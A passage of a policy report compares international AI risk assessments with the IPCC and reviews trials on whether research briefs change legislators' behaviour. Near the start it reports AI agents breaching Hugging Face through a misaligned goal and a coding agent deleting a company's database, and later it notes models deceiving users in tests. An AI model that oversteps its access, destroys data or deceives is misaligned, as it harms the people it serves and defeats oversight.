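The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered that summer's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said in the press release that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident*, 2026).

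The UN brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report uses a much narrower definition, in which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The coding agent that deleted a company's database might count under the brief's definition but not under the report's. The definitions differ even though Bengio led the work on both documents and they came out less than eight months apart.

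### Who approves the summary?

Both groups can be compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. The IPCC's most distinctive procedure is the approval of its summary for policymakers. Government delegates and lead authors meet to go through the text line by line. Delegates propose changes, and the authors can reject any that contradict the underlying chapters. They move on only when no government still objects.

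Neither AI group does this. In the Bletchley process, governments nominate reviewers, but the chair makes the final decisions. The UN resolution has no step for governments to approve the report, and the September press release says the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | The chair picks the writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The secretary-general proposes 40 names; the General Assembly votes | Elected scientists choose authors, mostly from government nominations |
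| Who settles the summary's wording? | The chair | The panel's members | Governments, line by line |
| Time between main reports | About a year | One year | Six to seven years |

The main benefit of line-by-line approval is that governments will find it awkward to dismiss the science later if they have accepted every sentence. Negotiators can also quote the summary to one another without reopening old arguments. But governments can still resist a report after approving its summary. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

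Government approval can also make the text less blunt. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that showed how emissions had grown in richer and poorer groups of countries. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that one section of the summary had lost almost three-quarters of its text. The full chapters kept the material, but few ministers read them. An AI summary that needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments might lose its plainest sentences, for example about how few companies can build the most advanced models.

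The other drawback is delay, although approval accounts for only part of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that long cycles also allow for extensive scientific review. AI may change too fast for such long cycles. According to a study that the UN panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, it would double about ten times over a six-year cycle, increasing roughly a thousandfold.

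Governments can also delay the IPCC by disagreeing about when to publish its reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that in October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree on the timing of the next set. India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya were among those that wanted some of the reports to come out after a UN review of climate action in 2028. The dispute shows how a few governments can hold up an assessment when everyone has to agree.

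There are compromises between full approval and none. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that a separate council review the UN report and add footnotes. The council could then register objections without changing the scientists' text.

The final resolution has no such council. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN. He recalls that those countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The resulting resolution was vague and did not explain how the panel should set its rules. After the February vote, Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

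### From delivery to influence

Governments clearly receive these reports. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, sent the first edition of the International AI Safety Report to the chair of a House of Commons committee on the day it came out, with a covering letter (Kyle, 2025). The Australian government presents the second edition on its website. The resolution gives the UN panel a place on the programme of an annual meeting on AI governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026, so UN delegates are very likely to encounter the panel's findings.

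Giving governments a shared scientific report doesn't guarantee that they will agree. In January 2025 the UK government said that the report's first edition would "inform crucial discussions" at the Paris AI summit the following month. Britain and the United States then declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which Britain said did not deal adequately with national security. The report may still have improved the discussions in Paris, but it did not bring the governments to a common position.

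Other publications often cite the reports, which is stronger evidence of use than delivery alone. The UN panel's preliminary report cites the International AI Safety Report at least four times, under two entries in its reference list. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper on coordinating governance, cites both assessments in a single note. A framework for managing loss-of-control incidents adopts the International AI Safety Report's wording as its definition, so the report affected how the framework sets up the problem.

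The International AI Safety Report has come closest to influencing legislation in California. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy cites its first edition, and state senator Scott Wiener drew on the California report when he revised SB 53, which became law in 2025. But Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who led the writing of the California report, also helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report. They know the underlying research well and might have given California the same advice even if nobody had consolidated it. Similarly, Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice on AI, so any resemblance between the Code and the International AI Safety Report could come from his involvement or from officials having read the report.

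To trace a report's influence on a law, a researcher would have to compare drafts from before and after the report came out, look for changes that match its findings, and ask the drafters why they made them. Counting citations would not be enough, since people can cite a report they learned nothing from or leave out one that informed them.

### When earlier assessments mattered

Historians and political scientists have done this kind of work for environmental assessments. The largest project, which Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues summed up in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), found that many assessments had little effect on policy. When assessments did have an effect, it usually depended less on the finished document than on scientists and future users talking to each other over several years. The idea that advice has to be salient, credible and legitimate came from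 this research programme.

Protecting the ozone layer is probably the best-known success of international scientific assessments. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), describes how several national bodies published separate assessments in the 1970s and early 1980s, which let each side pick the numbers it preferred. A single large international assessment in the mid-1980s made that harder, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Afterwards, panels that included industry engineers advised governments on which chemicals companies could replace and how quickly. Their advice helped governments tighten the protocol's limits repeatedly.

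The first part of this story supports consolidating the evidence on AI. The second part is less encouraging for the current reports. The engineers answered a practical question about what would work, but the UN panel admits that evidence on how well AI governance measures work in practice "remains thin", so it can't yet give governments the same kind of help.

European negotiations on acid rain suggest how governments might accept an assessment as their own without approving every line. In the early 1990s, negotiators used a computer model called RAINS to compare ways of cutting sulphur pollution across the continent. National experts had supplied and checked the data on their own countries, so their governments had reason to trust the results.

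These are case histories, and other events may explain much of the success. For example, scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and chemical companies could see that substitutes were feasible. AI companies have no obvious substitute for their most advanced models.

### Do the reports go out of date too quickly?

Some of the reports' numbers go out of date within months. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report said that 700 million or more people used leading AI systems each week, and by July the UN panel's figure was over a billion. The February report also said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. If that length has kept doubling every four to seven months, agents could complete tasks about three to six times as long by December.

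Shorter updates can help. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach while governments were still working out how to respond. But it released the text unedited, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Some parts of an assessment also stay useful longer than others. An explanation of why safety tests can miss dangerous behaviour, read by a minister in February, would still be useful in December even if every figure about AI capabilities had changed.

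### Are two reports one too many?

The two assessments share sources and people. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Both documents warn about loss of control, cyberattacks and the evidence dilemma, the problem that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. Because of this overlap, a minister who finds the same warning in both should not count it as two independent findings.

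Bengio's team says it narrowed the 2026 International AI Safety Report partly to complement the UN's work. The division makes some sense, since the UN panel covers human rights, language and the environment, which the safety report mostly leaves out. The UN panel has also published its executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, so officials in countries that had no part in the Bletchley process can read it. If officials have time for only one report, those responsible for cyber defence would get more from the International AI Safety Report, and those responsible for schools more from the UN's.

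### Balance and legitimacy

Critics of the UN panel have questioned its independence and its point of view. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without saying how much each gave. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because it believed the Russian expert had links to a state-owned bank.

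Members have to disclose their conflicts of interest, but outsiders can judge those conflicts only if the UN publishes the details. Excluding everyone with industry ties would rule out many of the people who understand the newest models. A limit of two members per employer at least prevents any one company from dominating the panel.

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" leaves out the people who design and train them, which could lead governments to overlook who is responsible for harm. Salvaggio acknowledges that the preliminary report attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions" on page 38, but readers are more likely to repeat the definition than that remark.

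The International AI Safety Report draws on people with a wider range of views than the reputation of its chair, Yoshua Bengio, might suggest. Bengio is well known for warning about catastrophic risks, as are two of the senior advisers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. But Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, have argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. Still, the chair chooses the writers and settles the wording, so readers have to trust one person's judgement more than they would with the IPCC.

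The American government's absence may be the most serious gap in the reports' legitimacy. It backed the International AI Safety Report in 2025 but not in 2026, and it voted against the UN panel's membership. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to estimates cited by the UN panel. China, which has 15 per cent, has been more favourable. It nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, and a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai welcomed the UN report as a sign that countries need not keep "talking past each other". American researchers helped to write both assessments, and members of Congress can use them regardless of the president's view. But a senator who cites the UN panel in a debate should expect opponents to reply that the United States voted against it.

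## Do written briefs change what legislators do?

Most legislators will learn about the international reports' findings from a short brief or an email, if at all. People who work on policy disagree about how useful briefs are. *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) cites one survey in which 79 per cent of respondents called briefs valuable, and another, covering Africa, Latin America and Asia, in which briefs ranked among the least useful sources of information for national policy.

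Randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a brief, are a better test than opinion surveys. One trial used emails about AI, but most have covered other subjects, including child abuse, veterans' benefits and local taxes.

### Getting legislators to open a brief

A brief can influence only the people who open it. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, tested whether certain kinds of evidence would attract more readers. In spring 2021 they emailed US state legislators twice, two weeks apart, and 12,662 emails reached 6,509 legislators. Each email offered a consultation with the lead researcher and linked to a one-page brief on adverse childhood experiences, such as abuse and neglect, which raise the risk of mental illness and addiction in adulthood.

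Legislators in some states received national figures on child maltreatment, others received figures for their own state, and a third group received state figures plus an estimate of what maltreatment cost the state's public services. An invisible image in each email recorded when somebody opened it, and each legislator had a unique link to the brief.

| First email | National figures | State figures | State figures and costs |
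|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the email | 18.5% | 14.9% | 22.8% |
| Opened the brief | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Asked for a consultation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

More offices opened the email that mentioned costs, but hardly any more opened the brief itself. Purtle and colleagues attribute the extra opens to the subject line, which promised information on economic impact. The second email produced a similar pattern, and the two emails together led to only 38 requests for a consultation. The paper's abstract reports that the cost version's opening rate was 42.6 per cent higher than that of the version with state figures alone, a figure calculated by dividing the gap by the midpoint of the two rates. Dividing by the lower rate, as is usual, gives about 53 per cent.

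Even the effect on opening is uncertain. The researchers assigned whole states to each version because colleagues in the same legislature might forward emails to one another. Legislators within a state tended to behave alike, so by a rough calculation the 6,509 legislators provided only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. After allowing for this, Purtle and colleagues estimated that the odds of opening the cost version were 1.21 times those for the national version. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.55 to 2.66, so the cost figures could have attracted many more readers or put many off.

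Democrats and Republicans also seemed to respond differently. Among Democrats, 28 per cent opened the cost version and 19 per cent the national one, while about 18 per cent of Republicans opened each. In an earlier survey, Republican legislators were especially likely to say that economic evidence and local data mattered to them, yet Republicans opened the version with only state figures less often than the national one. Legislators' stated preferences may be a poor guide to which briefs they will open.

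### Changing what legislators say

Persistent emailing may slightly change how legislators talk. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested a programme called SCOPE on members of state health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. They assigned 3,034 legislators to receive up to 75 emails over about a year, and 1,016 to receive none. In each email, a named researcher linked to a one- or two-page summary and offered to answer questions. The emails covered topics that legislative staff had been asking about, such as drug overdoses and child abuse during the pandemic.

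Scott and colleagues then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 phrases associated with research, such as "data shows" and "evidence-based". Legislators in the email group wrote 24 per cent more posts with such phrases (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 48 per cent). The absolute difference was small, an average of 1.59 posts each over 16 months compared with 1.36. They estimate that the emails led to 789 extra posts, which is about one for every four legislators in the email group, or about one for every 280 emails if each office received all 75.

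The trial did not measure whether the posts were accurate. A legislator who wrote that "data shows" COVID-19 is harmless would have counted as using research language. Nor did it measure bills or votes. The email group also wrote less about the creation of new knowledge, perhaps because the summaries gave the impression that enough research already existed. (The estimated drop was 69 per cent, though the abstract gives 31.)

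*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found that emails from lobbyists had no detectable effect on what legislators said publicly. It reports three experiments between 2016 and 2018, each with about 200 legislators in a north-eastern state. Lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators research on student aid or building grants and asked them to tweet their support. In 2016 legislators tweeted support for 1.4 per cent of the programmes they had received research on, compared with 2.9 per cent of the others. In 2017, when the lobbyist also posted paper copies, the figures were 2.4 and 3.4 per cent. In 2018 no legislator in either group tweeted support. The 2016 and 2017 experiments isolate the effect of the research fairly well, because legislators were asked to tweet about both programmes but were sent research on only one.

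### Changing what readers believe

Beynon and colleagues tested how a brief affects people who have agreed to read it. They emailed more than 75,000 people on development-research mailing lists, and 807 signed up. Most worked for aid organisations, charities or universities, so the results may not apply to legislators. Three groups received versions of a brief on whether farming projects improve children's nutrition, and a control group received a brief on a different subject.

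The brief did little to change strong existing beliefs, but it helped some people with no opinion form one that matched the evidence. The journal version of the study, *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), reached the same conclusion. Two versions of the brief included an opinion piece, credited to a named expert in one and an unnamed researcher in the other. Who was credited made no apparent difference to beliefs, but it did affect whether readers reported taking action, such as sharing what they had learned.

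The trial could easily have missed modest changes in belief. Half of the participants had dropped out by the first follow-up, which left about 100 people in each group. With groups of that size, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 to 0.7 points or more on a scale from 0 to 5.

Politicians sometimes change their minds when they see research. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) recruited 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. The officials estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality, saw the result of a real study and then estimated again. On average they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result, although about a quarter of them did not change their estimates.

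The Brazilian officials showed no sign of resisting findings that contradicted their expectations, unlike the Danish politicians in the experiments on public and private services. The subject may explain the difference, because few politicians' careers depend on a particular estimate of how preschool affects test scores. The Brazilian officials gave their new estimates within minutes, so this experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted.

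### Changing which bills legislators support

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), an experiment with 76 of the 99 members of a state's lower house. For each legislator, Zelizer randomly chose four of 16 bills on veterans' affairs. A staff member from the legislature's Veterans Caucus explained the four bills in a private meeting and handed over a one-page research report on each. One report, on a bill about military training courses and university scholarships, set out the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the likely cost.

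Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills they had discussed and 8.1 per cent of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). That is about 16 extra signatures across 304 legislator-bill pairs. The journal article, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018), reports the same result as a 60 per cent increase, which is accurate but sounds larger because the 8.1 per cent baseline is low.

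Only one of the 16 bills received any votes against it. That bill had a serious drafting error, and the staff member's briefing was critical. Among legislators who did not receive the briefing, 93 per cent voted for the bill, and those who did were 17 percentage points less likely to support it. This suggests that they paid attention to the content, and that the meetings did more than remind them to support veterans. But this is only one bill, and Zelizer singled it out after seeing what had happened.

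The experiment did not measure what legislators learned, and it can't separate the effect of the page from that of the conversation. A trial in the US Congress that put offices in touch with researchers has the same problem.

Camp and colleagues repeated the experiment in the same legislature a year later. Legislators cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills that the staff member had discussed with them, compared with 16.3 per cent of bills in the control group. But by chance, the staff member covered more of the popular bills. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect to 4.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −2 to 10.

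A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues gave other legislators the same information in person. This had no clear effect (an estimated −1.2 points, with an interval from about −5 to 3). Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. That is plausible, but the adjusted result for the staff member could also be due to chance.

### Changing policy

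Hjort and colleagues also tested whether presenting research to policymakers led them to adopt a policy. At a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in Brazil, they randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor presented studies of the letters' effects, showed a template, took questions and handed out a printed brief. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came.

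Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81 per cent of them. Attending the session raised a municipality's chance of using reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32 per cent. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 21 points.

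The session also seems to have changed officials' beliefs. Officials in the control group misjudged the letters' effect on tax compliance by an average of seven percentage points, and attending the session reduced this error by 1.4 points. The researchers could not observe whether more people paid their taxes. They also acknowledge that mayors might have adopted the letters after a simple recommendation, without hearing any evidence.

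### The outcomes side by side

| Outcome | Trial and method | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an email | Purtle and colleagues: costs and state data instead of national data | 22.8% instead of 18.5% | Odds ratio 0.55 to 2.66 |
| Opening the brief | Same emails | 3.3% instead of 2.9% | No clear difference |
| Replying to ask for advice | Same emails | 0.3% instead of 0.2% | No clear difference |
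| Using research language | Scott and colleagues: up to 75 emails | 24% more posts | 4% to 48% |
| Tweeting support | Camp and colleagues: research from lobbyists | −1.4, −0.9 and 0 points | No clear difference |
| Stated belief | Beynon and colleagues: a brief | Some new opinions, little change in strong ones | Small changes undetectable |
| Stated belief | Hjort and colleagues: a session and a brief | Error 1.4 points smaller | 0.4 to 2.4 |
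| Sponsoring a bill | Zelizer: a meeting and a page | +5.4 points | 1.1 to 9.6 |
| Sponsoring a bill | Camp and colleagues: the same, a year later | +4.0 points | −2 to 10 |
| Voting for a flawed bill | Zelizer: a meeting and a page | −17 points | About −34 to 1 |
| Adopting a policy | Hjort and colleagues: a session and a brief | +10.3 points | −0.1 to 20.7 |

In the trials that relied on written material, the effects faded quickly. The cost figures may have led more offices to open an email, but they didn't increase the number that opened the brief or asked for advice. A year of emails slightly changed the language of social media posts, but nobody checked whether the emails affected any bills.

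The larger effects on sponsorship and policy do not contradict this, because in those trials somebody explained the research in person. The trials lower in the table therefore differ from those above them in two ways, with outcomes that are harder to achieve and meetings instead of emails. None of these trials shows that a written brief alone changed a legislator's vote or a government's policy.

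### Being sent a brief and reading it

A trial may find no effect because the brief failed to persuade its readers or because hardly anyone read it. Suppose researchers email a brief on an AI bill to 1,000 legislators and send nothing to another 1,000. Thirty open it, about the same share as in the child maltreatment trial, and six of them cosponsor the bill because of it. The brief has persuaded a fifth of its readers, but it has raised cosponsorship among the 1,000 legislators who were sent it by only 0.6 percentage points.

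If 8 per cent of legislators would have cosponsored the bill anyway, chance alone would often produce a gap of a percentage point or more between the groups, so the researchers would probably report no effect. To detect an effect of 0.6 percentage points reliably, they would need about 32,000 legislators in each group, but the United States has only 7,383 state legislators.

Comparing legislators who opened the brief with those who didn't would not solve the problem, because those who are already interested are more likely to open it. The records of who opened an email are also imperfect. Some email programs block the invisible image that records an opening, while others load it before anyone has looked. Purtle and colleagues also could not tell whether a legislator or an aide had opened the email.

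Hjort and colleagues had assigned the invitations at random, so they compared all the invited mayors with all the others, whether or not they had attended. The published figures imply that an invitation raised the use of reminder letters by about 4 percentage points. If about 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, and the invitation made no difference to the rest, the effect on those who attended would be 4 divided by 0.38, or a little over 10 points.

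That calculation assumes that an invitation mattered only if the mayor attended. This isn't quite true, because the researchers later emailed the brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, but few clicked on the link, so the error is probably small. The 10-point effect also applies only to mayors who would attend such a session when invited, and those mayors were more often young and university-educated. A health ministry or AI institute deciding whether to run such sessions should plan around the 4-point effect, since it can invite people but can't make them come.

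Researchers can also send the control group a brief on another topic under the same subject line and compare those who opened each brief. The two groups should be similarly curious, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the content. Beynon and colleagues gave their control group an unrelated brief, though mainly to account for the effect of taking part in a study.

The simplest way to make sure legislators get the research is to deliver it in person. Zelizer's staff member met 74 of the 76 legislators, briefed another by phone and spoke to the last one's assistant. The veteran in the follow-up experiment reported meeting 22 of his 24 legislators, so unread messages are unlikely to explain his lack of success.

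The lobbyists' emails are harder to interpret. Several offices replied, and two aides said their legislator had publicly supported the programme, so at least some people saw the messages. But a handful of replies doesn't show how many of the 200 or so legislators read the research. The lobbyists may have needed a better way to reach legislators, if most ignored it, or a better argument, if most read it and were unmoved.

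### Do the results apply to AI risk?

The Brazilian mayors learned about a cheap remedy, tax reminder letters, whose benefits researchers had already measured. In Peru, for example, a reminder letter had increased tax compliance by 10 per cent. A mayor who believed this could copy the template and start sending letters without a new law or much political risk. AI risk has few remedies like this. The UN's scientific panel found little evidence on how well AI governance measures work, so a legislator may accept that AI agents can escape human control and still not know which rule would prevent it.

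The setting was also unusual. Almost everyone wanted to help veterans, the legislature was part-time and had few staff, and none of the 737 groups with registered lobbyists represented veterans. Legislators therefore had little reliable information and welcomed a single page of it. Zelizer doubts that a page would change a US senator's position on a prominent issue such as health care reform. It probably wouldn't change positions on a national ban on superintelligence either, which many groups are already fighting over. His results may apply better to a technical bill on reporting AI incidents in a small state, if few members have heard of it and a trusted staff member can explain it.

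Some kinds of evidence have no good equivalent for certain AI risks. To estimate what child maltreatment cost each state, Purtle and colleagues multiplied the number of reported cases by the average lifetime cost of a case. The same method could work for AI-assisted fraud, given decent records. But a catastrophic loss of control over AI has no past cases to count, so any cost figure would rest on a disputed forecast.

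The nutrition brief is a closer comparison for a brief on AI risk because its evidence was inconclusive. Families in the farming projects ate more of the promoted foods, but the studies were too small to show whether children were better nourished. If legislators respond like the readers in that trial, a brief on AI risk would have the most effect on those who haven't yet formed a view. That would give an advantage to whoever reaches them first, whether a scientific panel, a company or a campaign group.

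Like AI, the pandemic emails' subject was urgent and the science on it kept changing. But Scott and colleagues warn against applying their results to other subjects, because the pandemic may have affected how much legislators wanted research.

None of these trials measured whether legislators coordinated better. Two legislators in the SCOPE trial could both have cited more research while arguing for opposite policies. The Brazilian mayors could each adopt reminder letters without consulting anyone else, whereas states that want compatible rules for AI developers must consider one another's laws.

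Zelizer's experiment gives some reason to expect the opposite. The briefings had the most effect on legislators who often supported the bill sponsor's other proposals, and little or none on those who rarely did. Zelizer describes this as polarisation. A briefing can therefore win more cosponsors for a bill while widening the gap between its supporters and everyone else.

Researchers could test coordination directly by briefing every member of some randomly chosen committees and no one on the others. They could then check whether members of the briefed committees listed more similar priorities or wrote bills with compatible definitions. Each committee would count as one case, whatever its size, so the researchers would need many committees, probably from several states.

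## What happens when lawmakers are briefed on AI?

The one randomised trial about AI, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), tested whether an email could get a legislator's attention. In late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email nearly all US state legislative offices, more than 7,300 in total.

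Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as controls, with only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each pair, one email stressed economic and technological competition and the other stressed ethics. The competition story was about the race between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

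The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The abstract gives only these relative increases, and the number of extra responses depends on how many offices responded to the control emails:

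| If this share responded to the control email | Extra responses per 1,000 emails with expert information | Extra responses per 1,000 emails with a story |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3 |
| 3% | 8 | 10 |
| 5% | 14 | 17 |
| 10% | 28 | 34 |

About 3 per cent of recipients opened the brief in the child maltreatment emails described in the last section. At that rate, a think tank would need to send about 100 emails with a story to gain one extra response.

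The gap between stories and expert information is too small to matter. If the offices were split evenly, each of the three approaches reached about 2,430 of them. With a control rate of 3 per cent, the difference between a 28 per cent increase and a 34 per cent increase would be four or five offices, and chance alone would often produce a bigger gap. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expert information, but no better.

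In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff call the stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information. But a click shows only that a reader was interested, and an aide may read a story about a wrongful arrest without changing their opinion of facial recognition. The control emails linked to a think tank's home page, which is less interesting than a story or a fact sheet, so some of the increase in clicks may reflect the appeal of the link.

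Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition, regardless of the legislator's party. This surprised the researchers, because policymakers often talk about AI as a tool of innovation. A group worried about China and a group worried about wrongful arrests could therefore each get the attention of the same legislature. The trial did not test whether the two kinds of email left legislators with different priorities, though that seems quite possible.

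Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did those in states with little experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff point out that this makes it harder to inform legislators cheaply, because the offices with the least access to information may be the hardest to reach. These findings are weaker evidence than the comparison between emails, because they compare existing groups of states that differ in many other ways.

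Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. The same two researchers and a colleague later published a survey of 129 state legislators (Jacobson and colleagues), but it asked for opinions and did not test any messages. A repeat might well give different results, since AI was an unusual subject for state legislators in 2021 and more than 1,000 state bills a year now deal with it.

### ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians

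The fullest account of what happens in the briefings comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with the UK's parliaments, has published two long posts about her briefings. Her judgements of how well they went need some caution, because she is describing her own work for a campaign. Her record of what she said and how people answered is still useful, because few people who brief politicians write this down.

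In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports giving 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She met a parliamentarian in 126 of them and only staff in the other 14. The sample spanned several parties and was 42 per cent MPs, 35 per cent members of the House of Lords, and 22 per cent members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She had expected meetings with different parties to feel quite different, but found that a parliamentarian's background, such as a degree in computer science or a child working in technology, mattered more than party.

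In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) sets out the talking points she used in meetings that lasted about 45 minutes. She opened with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and handed over the list of signatories, which included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She started there because she thought lawmakers would not believe an unknown policy adviser who simply said AI could kill everyone.

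Then she explains why these people are worried. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but AI models learn from data, and even their developers understand little of what goes on inside them. She gives examples of models deceiving their users in tests, and compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies have to prove safe before the public uses them. She also brings newspaper articles and a poll in which 79 per cent of the British public supported an AI regulator. About 80 per cent of the pitch stays the same between meetings, and she uses the rest to try new arguments.

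At the end of a briefing, García Martínez asks the parliamentarian to support ControlAI's statement. By mid-May 2025, after more than 70 briefings, a third of the lawmakers she had met had done so. By February 2026 the statement had more than 100 supporters. She doesn't say how many of them she had briefed, so we can't use that total to calculate what share of briefed lawmakers sign. Some supporters may have heard about the campaign from colleagues or constituents.

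#### What a signature means

The statement has three parts. The first accurately reports what the signatories of the 2023 statement said. The second adds that superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security". The third urges the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. A Labour MP could sign mainly because Labour made that promise, and an opposition MP mainly because the government had not kept it. Neither would necessarily consider AI a higher priority than housing or hospitals. The statement also doesn't mention a ban, which ControlAI began to press for more directly once parliamentarians knew the subject better.

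Parliamentarians are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so García Martínez ignores compliments and counts actions, such as signing the statement or introducing her to a colleague. This is sensible, although parliamentarians may also sign out of politeness, especially when asked in person.

The bigger problem is that the lawmakers who came to the meetings may not have been typical. If ControlAI had written to 700 parliamentarians and 70 had agreed to meet, the third of them who signed would be about 3 per cent of those invited, and they might already have been worried about AI. She says that cold emails worked better than she expected, but not how many she sent.

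Without a comparison group, it is also hard to separate the effect of the briefings from other causes. García Martínez herself mentions sexualised deepfakes, which made the harms of AI harder for Parliament to ignore, and how fast the technology was improving. She describes support growing in three stages. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, the next 30 or 40 came steadily as she held more briefings, and after that existing supporters began to introduce their colleagues. In December 2025 MPs called in debates for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium. We would expect growth like this if the campaign was working, but also if British politicians were becoming more worried about AI for other reasons.

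Some of her findings don't need a comparison group. When ControlAI first showed the statement to a few MPs and aides, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians have since signed it, so the prediction was wrong whatever their reasons for signing. She also estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians at the meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. One said that if a company's AI posed an unacceptable risk, its board would stop the project. Some thought that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. Researchers writing a brief for legislators could easily overlook these beliefs, because nobody they work with holds them.

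#### Her practical advice

Much of the advice in the two posts would apply to any briefing. Parliamentarians have to explain their position to constituents and colleagues, so she prefers to make a few simple points they can repeat rather than a detailed argument they will forget. She gives every party the same message and says so when a question is outside her expertise. She tests new explanations on staff first, because they ask more questions and are franker about what they didn't follow.

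One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do about the problem, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now brings up possible next steps earlier in the meeting. This fits the experience of the Brazilian mayors, who left their session on tax reminders with a template they could use the following week.

She says less about presenting the other side. When parliamentarians suggest that technology companies exaggerate the dangers to attract investors, she replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares by speaking out. These are good reasons to think the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. A parliamentarian who heard only this briefing might not learn that other prominent researchers expect AI to change society slowly and manageably.

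### An eight-page briefing book

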